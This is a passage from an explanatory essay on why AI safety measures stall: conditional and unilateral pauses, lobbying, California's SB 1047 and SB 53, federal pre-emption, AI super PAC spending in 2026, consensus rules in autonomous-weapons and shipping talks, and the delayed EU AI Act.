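| Situation | What Anthropic undertakes |
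|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A rival has a markedly better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying |
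| The race is close and at least one rival is careless | No commitment to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The situation in the last row is the dangerous one in most race models. Anthropic is free to continue if even one rival is careless or takes precautions that Anthropic cannot assess.

Anthropic admits that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to tell which situation it is in. This uncertainty can undo a conditional pledge even if every company is honest. Suppose five companies each promise to stop once they have strong evidence that the others are stopping, and each independently has a 70 per cent chance of finding the evidence strong enough. All five would stop only 17 per cent of the time. A company that would lose by stopping also has a reason to judge the evidence weak, and if the condition for stopping is vague, nobody can prove that it broke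 its promise.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes the ability to judge how dangerous a development is from the ability to hold back when necessary. A conditional pledge requires both, and a way to judge what rivals are doing.

### Should a company stop first?

In autumn 2026, writers who agreed that frontier AI was dangerous argued over whether a careful company should stop alone. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) criticised what he called "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that safety-minded companies and countries must stop even if they expect the race to continue, and that safety-minded employees should quit. Three days later, Irving (2026) replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a company could pause alone in a more sensible way.

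Alexander assumes that a global pause would be best but may not happen, so he thinks the careful companies need a fallback. In his Plan C, they stay as far ahead as possible and pause together shortly before AI becomes superintelligent. They use their lead to work on alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals people intend, and release a system just before careless rivals overtake them. Mowshowitz (2026) opposes Alexander's conclusion in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* but calls the need to plan for failure Alexander's strongest point. Someone can accept that point and still support Irving's proposal.

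Alexander and Irving first disagree over Alexander's next premise, that those who want companies to stop unilaterally have no plan for what to do if the race continues. Irving calls this a strawman. In his version, a company announces that it has stopped research on new capabilities, and resumes training if this does not lead others to pause.

Alexander also assumes that a company stopping alone gives up the lead his fallback requires. Irving would limit this loss by having the company define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with rivals, and move staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. The company would still lose some of its lead, and perhaps some researchers who wanted to keep building more capable models.

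The payoffs above show why the right to resume matters. Suppose a company stops alone for one period and loses 1. If its rival then follows, both stop for ten more periods and the company gains 2 in each. If the rival doesn't follow, the company resumes racing. The trial is worthwhile if the chance that the rival will follow is above 5 per cent. If the company had to stay stopped for all eleven periods regardless, the chance would have to be above 37 per cent. The rival also has more reason to follow if the company can resume, because it would get 3 a period by stopping and only 1 in a renewed race. If the company had stopped for good, the rival would get 5 a period by continuing to race. This calculation leaves out any permanent damage from losing a lead, which worries Alexander most.

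Another premise is that stopping alone does little to bring about a global pause. Mowshowitz thinks resignations and public warnings do raise awareness, and that moderate versions of the strategy probably help even Plan C. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, makes the related argument that the United States should pause first to show China it is serious, then negotiate, and resume only if talks fail and China seems determined to race. These are all predictions about how rivals would respond, and no frontier company has yet tested them with a full pause.

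Irving also disputes the idea that companies will always find it easier to promise a conditional pause than to pause. A conditional promise commits them to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals are doing and why, and he doubts that companies tend to act on such evidence. A company can start its own pause on a date it chooses. Under his plan, though, the company must still judge whether enough rivals have followed, and it will be under pressure to decide that they have not.

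Plan C also assumes that the careful companies will actually stop at the last moment, the point at which the firm in the earlier example had 30 to gain by going on. Alexander lists making sure that they will stop among the things his plan needs. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that the plan is in practice the same as ordinary racing, because any company can believe that it is the good one and must get there first. In a reply quoted by Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander accepts some risk that the careful companies will fail to agree on a pause.

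Irving is more convincing on limited pauses, because most of Alexander's objections are about a company that stops and never restarts. Alexander's case is stronger if leads are short and impossible to recover. Even then, his plan would require companies to keep a promise when they would gain most by breaking it.

### Ways to bind a future self

In the earlier example, the company continues because stopping would leave it 30 worse off. To bind the company, a commitment must make stopping at least as good for it as continuing, or give the decision to someone else.

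A law can make promises of restraint harder to break or withdraw. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to a million dollars per violation. That makes it riskier for a company to quietly break its framework, but the fine is small for a frontier company. Companies also write their own frameworks and may revise them if they publish the new version and explain the changes. A law that set the thresholds itself would be harder to escape, though a later legislature could still repeal it.

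Liability could also make the company stop without any promise, if the threat of lawsuits raised its expected loss from 30 to more than 60. But the company can't pay more than it owns, and the threat deters its leaders less if they think a disaster is unlikely.

A company can also give outsiders power over its decisions. Anthropic, for example, needs the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose outside reviewers for its risk reports. If the company justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other developers' systems pose risks anyway, both its board and the trust must approve the report. But the board only has to consult the trust before changing the policy that sets these rules. Even a board with full legal authority may not be able to use it. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days, after nearly all the staff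 threatened to leave. A board that ordered a pause could face the same threat, although the 2023 dispute was over something else.

Published triggers let employees and outsiders see when a company should stop, so its reputation suffers if it does not. But the company can revise the triggers. Kydland and Prescott suggested that governments should make policy rules slow and difficult to change except in emergencies, for example by delaying new rules for two years. A company could likewise promise to wait several months before any weakening of its triggers takes effect. Anthropic promises to publish a revised policy no later than the day it takes effect, which may give critics no time to object.

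## Lobbying: how the division of costs and gains blocks rules

A law can hold a company to its promise after the company has changed its mind, but a legislature has to pass it first. Companies that expect the law to cost them money will lobby against it, and they can win even when the law would do more good than harm.

Suppose a safety rule would cost each of ten firms $50 million and give each of forty million people a benefit worth $20. The firms would lose $500 million and the public would gain $800 million, for a net gain of $300 million. Now suppose that $5 million of lobbying against the rule lowers its chance of passing by 20 percentage points, and that money spent supporting it works equally well. A firm that spends the $5 million expects to save $10 million, so lobbying pays even if the other nine firms contribute nothing. A citizen who gives $5 to support the rule raises its chance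 of passing by one in five million, which is worth four millionths of a dollar to her.

If all forty million people gave $5, they would raise $200 million, four times what the firms would spend at $5 million each. But each person does better by letting the others give, so Olson's argument about free riding applies to the people a rule is meant to protect.

The Chicago economist George Stigler took the argument further in 1971, arguing that industries generally obtain their regulation and shape it for their benefit. For instance, the American agency that licensed airlines had not admitted a new major carrier since its creation in 1938. On this view, a small group with much at stake can get rules it wants as well as block rules it dislikes.

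In 1980 the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by who pays and who gains.

| | A few pay | Nearly everyone pays |
|---|---|---|
| **A few gain** | Two organised sides fight, as employers and unions do over labour law | One organised group gets its way and the public barely notices, as with many licensing rules |
| **Nearly everyone gains** | The losers organise, and someone has to rouse the public | Neither side has much reason to organise, as with state pensions |

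Safety rules for frontier AI belong in the bottom left cell. Wilson thought such rules sometimes pass, usually when a skilled advocate uses a scandal or a disaster. Ralph Nader's 1965 book on unsafe cars helped bring about a federal car safety law the next year. AI safety has a further handicap because many of the people it would protect live abroad or are not yet born, and so have no vote.

### Domestic conflict or fear of free riders

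The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger think that conflict within countries explains climate inaction better than free riding between them. In "Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma" (2020), they reviewed statistics, archives and interviews, and concluded that governments adopt climate policies whatever other countries do, with or without a treaty to restrain free riders. Finland, Norway and Sweden were taxing carbon by 1991, before the first climate treaty. The European Union opened its emissions market in 2005, four years after the United States abandoned Kyoto. According to Aklin and Mildenberger, climate policy depends on whether the groups that would gain from it are stronger at home than those that would lose, such as coal companies and their workers.

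Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, reply that this evidence cannot settle the question. Standard models of free riding predict neither that countries will match one another's policies nor that they will do nothing without a treaty. In the filtering game, for instance, a change by one operator does not lead the other to change. A country may also cut some emissions without a treaty because it receives part of the benefit, yet still cut far less than would be best for everyone. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023), in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, maintain that evidence for free riding is still missing.

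If Kennard and Schnakenberg are right, the early carbon taxes aren't evidence against the free-riding theory, but the theory also becomes harder to disprove. Aklin and Mildenberger conceded in 2020 that the two accounts often predict the same behaviour. The accounts differ more clearly on what would happen if circumstances changed.

| Change | If free riding is the main obstacle | If domestic conflict is the main obstacle |
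|---|---|---|
| A new party takes office | Little happens, because the country's costs and benefits are the same | Policy may reverse |
| The government compensates the losing industry | Little happens | Opposition weakens |
| A treaty penalises outsiders | More countries act | Little happens, unless the treaty strengthens one side at home |

America's exits from the Paris Agreement fit the right-hand column, as do three experiments in ten large emitting countries. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger found that a government's pledge raised public support for ambitious policy in other countries only when the pledge was unconditional. If people mainly feared free riders, pledges to act if others did should have raised support too. But the experiments measured public opinion, and a government may be more suspicious of its rivals than its voters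 are.

The two mechanisms can also reinforce each other. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation* observes that the costs of climate action fall heavily on fossil fuel producers, who pass them on to consumers or lobby to prevent them. It treats the resulting inaction as a collective-action problem between states. Lobbyists can in turn cite other countries' inaction. When the US Senate voted in 1997 against exempting developing countries, it made an argument about free riders that American industry groups and unions had been pressing on it.

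### California's SB 1047 and what survived of it

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", a phrase Digital Trends quotes from the bill. This duty applied to models the company directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would also have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. It would have protected whistleblowers and let the state's attorney general sue companies that broke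 the rules, CFO Dive reports.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Advocacy groups and Hollywood performers also supported it. Opponents had won concessions in August, when legislators dropped a planned agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic had asked for changes of this kind and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Both houses passed the bill by wide margins, but the Chamber of Commerce and other groups urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it (Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*), and he did so on 29 September.

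The reasons Newsom (2024) gave concerned the bill's design. He argued that it selected models by size and cost, although smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous, and so could give the public a "false sense of security". Its standards did not depend on whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data, so strict rules would have applied even to basic functions of a large model. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and said that a California-only law might well be justified if it was based on evidence. He had begun by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were based in California.

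A year later, he signed SB 53, a successor by the same senator. Its main duties apply to developers that train models above the same 10²⁶ threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes, and the developer must publish it |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing a model that is too dangerous | Yes | No, but the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment |
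| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No, but the developer must say how far it used outside evaluators |
| Reports of safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Highest penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used for training, 30 per cent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

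For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the maximum penalty for one violation fell from $100 million to $1 million. The duties to stop, shut down and submit to audits, which could have made a company lose a product, did not survive. The remaining duties mostly require companies to disclose information.

Newsom's main objection in 2024 also applies to SB 53, which singles out developers by size too. That casts some doubt on whether size decided the veto, though a crude threshold does less damage in a law that only requires disclosure. In June 2025, a group of academics he had appointed to advise him recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, the same measures that became law. SB 53 required much less of the firms with reason to fight it than the vetoed bill did. Nobody outside Newsom's office can say how much of that change came from the academics'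 advice and how much from the companies.

### Attempts to override the states

A company that fails to block a law in California can still lobby Congress to pre-empt it, or override it with federal law. Because a federal law can pre-empt the laws of every state, one victory in Congress is worth as much to the industry as fifty in state capitals. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the clause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because the clause's own supporters voted to drop it after a compromise collapsed. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed that December. President Trump then issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband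 funding from states that kept them.

The industry was the concentrated interest in these defeats, but unlike in the worked example, its opponents also had much to lose from pre-emption. Governors and attorneys general of both parties would have lost powers, and child safety groups and musicians' organisations already had staff and lobbyists. In Wilson's scheme, this was a fight between two organised sides.

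In March 2026 the White House (2026) asked Congress to override state AI laws that imposed "undue burdens". Under its framework, states would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, their control over where data centres go, and rules for their own use of AI. They could not regulate how companies develop AI or penalise a developer for someone else's illegal use of its model. The White House also asked Congress not to create a new federal body to make AI rules.

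In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). In exchange, it would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that unions and consumer groups objected. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

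The state laws were still in place in early December 2026. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither a president nor a federal agency can erase them, and has contested every federal move since the executive order (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differing state laws to remain in place after the elections, but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

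### Money in the 2026 elections

Much of the lobbying money went into the congressional elections of November 2026 through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and supports light regulation and a single national standard. In its report for January to March 2026, Leading the Future (2026) declared $25 million in receipts, which matches two gifts of $12.5 million from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker page based on campaign filings, puts the network's receipts for the election cycle at $80.8 million and its election spending at $37.6 million across 50 races. Andreessen, Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $75 million of the receipts, so four people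 bore nearly all the cost of a campaign that reached every region of the country.

By April, the network and its affiliates said they had raised a larger sum, over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). One affiliate, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors, so outsiders cannot check that figure.

The side that favours regulation also had money. A rival network, Public First, backs stronger safeguards, and its advocacy arm said in June that it had raised more than $80 million (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

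AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The table combines Sataua's figures with figures from Citation Needed and from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
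| South Carolina, Senate | $5.2 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | None reported | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th district | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
| Montana 1st district | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | None reported | Flint conceded |
| Colorado 8th district | None reported | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |

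Bores co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future spent nearly all of its attack money against him. He lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, also reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The AI networks may have spent mainly to deter legislators rather than to win seats. They copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that raised a large fund to punish its critics and reward its friends. A legislator who saw $8 million arrive in one House primary may decide not to write a RAISE Act of her own, and that decision would not be visible in election results. But a threat weakens when its targets see it fail, and White thinks politicians now have much less reason to fear Fairshake. Sledge reports that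 by late October only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, which observers attributed to public anger over data centres and lost jobs.

The advertisements often appealed to loyalties unrelated to AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", President Trump's movement, and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". When voters did decide directly on AI's local costs, they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Those costs are concentrated among people who live beside data centres, who worry about their electricity bills and water and know whom to blame.

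### When an incumbent asks for rules

Anthropic's part in these campaigns raises a question about motives that the economist Bruce Yandle, a former regulator, discussed in 1983. He argued that lasting regulation often needs two groups of supporters, one that provides a public reason and another that has money at stake. For example, some American states and counties forbid the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers quietly support them because the laws close their competitors for a day.

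Such a coalition can get a useful law passed and also distort it. When Congress tightened the rules for coal power stations in 1977, environmentalists wanted cleaner air, and eastern coal producers wanted to keep selling their high-sulphur coal. The resulting rules in effect made new power stations install scrubbers, which clean the smoke, even if they burned cleaner western coal. Utilities could have avoided much of the sulphur pollution more cheaply by switching to cleaner coal.

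Large AI companies could gain from regulation as the bootleggers did. A testing programme that costs $20 million a year takes 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, but 10 per cent for one that earns $200 million. If this cost drives out the smaller company, the larger one may recover more than it spent on testing. This would be regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to serve the regulated firms instead of the public.

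In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asks for binding rules modelled on those for aviation. Companies would have to submit models trained with more than a set amount of computing to independent tests for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could block a model that failed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that the proposal would bring new accusations that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Critics later made the same accusation about the 2026 plan to slow frontier AI.

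A sincere company and a scheming one would both publish this essay, so it isn't evidence of which Anthropic is. The contents of the rule are better evidence. A computing threshold exempts small firms, which counts against the charge of scheming, although a challenger would reach the threshold just as it began to threaten the leaders. Support for a rule is also better evidence of sincerity if the rule would burden the supporter. SB 53 placed little burden on Anthropic, which already published a safety framework. A government power to block its models would be a far greater burden, but Axios noted that the idea went well beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and a company risks little by asking for a rule that nobody is about to pass.

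Suspicion of incumbents' motives does harm even when it is mistaken. Incumbents know the most about the dangers of their own systems, so legislators who discount what incumbents say lose some of the best evidence for a rule. A rule can also be worth having even when its loudest supporter stands to gain from it, as cleaner air was in 1977.

### The case against the rules

Some opponents of AI safety laws have motives other than profit, and some of their arguments hold regardless of who makes them. One is that the laws could slow innovation. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote that SB 1047, though well meant, would harm American innovation (Fortune, 2024). She had founded an AI company that had raised $230 million, but the gains she was defending are spread as thinly as the gains from safety. Patients who miss out on a cure because AI never helped to discover it don't know what they lost,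 so they have no reason to lobby. Amodei is also concerned about delays in medicine, and wants regulators to approve AI-assisted discoveries faster. Similar concerns about competitiveness preceded the European Union's decision to postpone some of its AI rules.

Small firms object to state laws, even though SB 1047 would not have bound many of them directly, since no start-up was likely to spend $100 million on training a model in 2024. A start-up that builds on someone else's model suffers if the developer withholds it, and one that sells across the country may face fifty sets of rules, each with a fixed cost. The White House makes the related point that AI development crosses state lines. Because a developer trains one model for everyone, the strictest large state can end up setting policy for the rest. This is a good argument for a national standard, but a weaker argument for overriding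 the states before Congress has agreed on that standard.

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are even harder to fit into such laws. Their developers cannot recall copies or prevent others from changing them. SB 1047 did not require developers to shut down copies outside their control, but it did require them to take reasonable care to prevent serious harm from many modified versions. A cautious lawyer might have advised against releasing the weights, and withholding them would have hurt the researchers and small companies that rely on open models. Supporters of the bill answered that a developer who cannot recall a model should be more careful before releasing it.

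The hardest objection to answer is that nobody knew how large the risk was. Amodei himself writes that in 2023 and 2024 there was a high risk that early legislation would be ineffective, adding pointless duties while missing the real dangers. The example at the start of this section treated the public's gain of $800 million as certain. If there is only an even chance that the danger exists, the expected gain is $400 million, less than the $500 million the rule would cost. The rule is worth having only if the chance is above 62.5 per cent. Firms that tell a legislature the danger is doubtful may therefore be right, even if they say so out of self-interest.

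Waiting for better evidence also has a drawback, because a technology becomes harder to control once an industry has grown up around it. If a year's delay in the example allowed harm that a later law could not undo, the public could lose more than $800 million, and a smaller chance of danger would justify acting at once.

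## Approval: how vetoes, consensus rules and delay stop agreed measures

A measure can also fail when nobody lobbies against it. In 1966 the Economic Development Administration, a US federal agency, committed about $23 million to public works in Oakland, California, to create some 3,000 jobs, mainly for unemployed people from minorities. City leaders, employers and community groups wanted the money and the jobs. Three years later the agency had spent about $3 million and few of the jobs existed. The largest project, an aircraft hangar, had stalled over its rising cost and how the airline would train and hire workers.

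The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky told this story in *Implementation* (1984, first published in 1973). They blamed "the complexity of joint action", which *The EDA in Oakland*, a retrospective, treats as the book's main diagnosis. Participants who agreed on the goal still had other commitments, their own legal procedures and different ideas of what was urgent.

Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 separate agreements that the programme needed. If each is reached independently with probability *p*, the probability of reaching all 70 is *p*⁷⁰.

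| Chance of each approval | Chance of all 70 | Approvals needed to make failure the likelier result |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 in 6 million | 4 |
| 90% | 0.06% | 7 |
| 95% | 3% | 14 |
| 99% | 49% | 69 |

Many large programmes succeed, although this arithmetic implies that hardly any should. Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that real approvals are seldom independent, final or separate. A proposer can ask again after a refusal, bundle several approvals into one decision, start with the parties most likely to agree so that others follow, or cut the plan down until it needs fewer approvals. These tactics make success much more likely, even if the chance of a first refusal stays at 5 per cent.

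| What changes | Chance of full approval |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% |
| The proposer drops half the plan, leaving 35 approvals | 17% |
| She bundles the 70 approvals into ten decisions | 60% |
| She can ask each party a second time | 84% |
| Each approval halves the chance that the next party refuses | 90% |

None of these figures was measured. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, found no empirical basis for the probabilities in the original model and concluded that its result depends on its assumptions. The second table also depends on its assumptions. But the comparison does show that a long chain of approvals is dangerous when refusals are final or there is no time to ask again. A plan that needs 70 approvals, with a 5 per cent refusal rate, would be refused three or four times on average. If each appeal takes three months and the appeals follow one another, they add nine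 to twelve months.

### What a consensus rule does to a text

A veto player is a person or body whose consent is needed to change a policy. The US Senate is one, because the United States cannot ratify a treaty without its consent. George Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players* (2002) that a policy can be replaced only by one that every veto player prefers. Adding a veto player can reduce the number of such alternatives but never increase it. The distance between the players' views matters more than the number of players, since a new player whose views lie between those of existing players rules out no further alternatives.

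Suppose five states are negotiating a rule whose strictness can range from 0 (no rule) to 10. Their preferred levels are 1, 4, 6, 7 and 8, and each accepts any rule that is at least as close to its preference as having no rule is. The most reluctant state therefore accepts anything up to 2, and the next accepts anything up to 8.

| States that must agree | Strictest text that can pass |
|---|---|
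| Three of five | 10 |
| Four of five | 8 |
| All five | 2 |

Adding a sixth state that preferred 5 would leave the all-party consensus at 2. If the most reluctant state wanted no rule at all, consensus would produce no rule, however strongly the others wanted one, unless they could offer that state something in return for agreeing.

Advocates who expect a proposal to be blocked have a reason to weaken it before anyone objects. If a strict rule is worth 100 and has a 20 per cent chance of passing, its expected value is 20. A weaker rule worth 40 with a 70 per cent chance has an expected value of 28. *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption* (Zeckhauser, 1981) examines ten American environmental laws to see how legislators spread gains and losses to win support, for instance by coupling a measure with other legislation or phasing it in.

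### Autonomous weapons: from "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980 restricts landmines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and some other arms through separate protocols. Its parties decide by consensus, so one state can block a decision. In 2014 they began discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, and a formal expert group has met since 2017. A review conference in 2021 did not agree to start treaty negotiations. In 2023 the parties told the group to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument and report to the next review conference, but they did not settle whether the instrument would be binding.

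That conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding text in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the wording through the final days.

| Time | What the draft said |
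|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with every operative part in dispute and "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
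| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no mention of prohibitions |

Thursday's alternative repeated the 2023 mandate, so it would have changed little for the expert group. The final wording leaves open what the instrument will contain and whether it will be binding. It also keeps the consensus rule, so any state can also block the next step.

Løvold supports a treaty, and some of his account comes from informal talk, including a report that the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. But the specific objections Løvold reports from the last hours are all Russian, so the American share of responsibility is less clear.

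The majority could move to a forum where no state has a veto. The UN General Assembly decides by vote, and in December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 to 3. States also avoided the CCW's consensus rule by writing separate treaties against anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. States that used the veto usually stay out of agreements made elsewhere, and for autonomous weapons they include some of the main developers.

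### Shipping: a majority that did not vote

The International Maritime Organization's fishing treaty took decades to gather members, but the organization has a faster procedure for pollution. Two thirds of the voting parties can amend MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships. The amendment then takes effect without waiting for ratifications, unless a third of the parties, or parties with half the world's shipping tonnage, object by the deadline.

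In April 2025 the agency approved a draft Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16. Ships would have had to use steadily cleaner fuel, measured against a lenient and a strict target, and pay if they fell short. The money would have helped developing countries clean up their shipping. When states met in October to adopt the framework, the United States threatened its supporters with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year. The motion needed only a simple majority, rather than the two thirds required for adoption, and it passed by 57 to 49.

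In September of the following year, Schuler (2026) reported in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* that the framework had come through another round of talks largely intact. In late November, a working group failed to agree on a text. Japan and Singapore had led informal talks, but some states objected even to formal recognition of a summary of them, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026). Several delegations argued that mandatory payments fell outside the relevant part of MARPOL.

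The International Maritime Organization (IMO) had reserved 4 December for a vote on adopting its Net-Zero Framework. On the first morning of that week's committee meeting, it extended the meeting into that day instead, as Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports. States left London with an outline for a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027.

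Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) compares the outline with the framework. The outline replaces the framework's two targets with one that splits in two at an unspecified later date, and it leaves out the figures. A company that missed its target could invest in clean shipping projects, and perhaps earn a return on them, instead of paying into the fund. Ships would start to comply in 2030, two years later than under the framework. This is the second retreat for Pacific island states, which had already given up the flat levy on emissions they first asked for.

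World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blames "a handful of countries", since most supported the core design. But in the October 2025 vote, more than half of the states that took sides chose delay, though some did so under threat. In November 2026 a majority of the states that spoke still backed the design, but adoption required two thirds of voters, and nobody knows how a vote would have gone.

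The agency's head, Arsenio Dominguez, had another reason to avoid a vote. According to *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026), he argued that forcing a decision could complicate later work on guidelines, verification and certification. Those steps need cooperation from states that would have lost the vote. A body with majority voting can therefore come to rely on consensus, which gives objectors a veto that its rules do not provide. Shipowners were disappointed too, because their association wants to know the rules before its members spend billions on ships that run on new fuels.

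### The EU AI Act: late standards and a late postponement

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 without a veto from any state. It bans some uses of AI and sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Companies need technical standards to know how to meet those duties. In May 2023, the European Commission asked two standards bodies to write them. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The first of the standards appeared only in October 2026. Many governments were also late in setting up the authorities to supervise the rules. This case resembles Oakland more than Geneva, because the participants had accepted the goal but the work still fell behind.

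The postponement that the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 also needed approval. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists opinions from the European Central Bank and two advisory bodies, and work by five parliamentary committees. Negotiators had expected a deal in late April, but they still disagreed about AI in regulated products, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. They reached a deal in May, and Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before many of the duties it postponed would have applied.

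| Duties for high-risk AI | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses, such as hiring, education and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The law did not roll back rules already in force, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, calls "the AI Act was delayed" a misleading summary. The law also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and these bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

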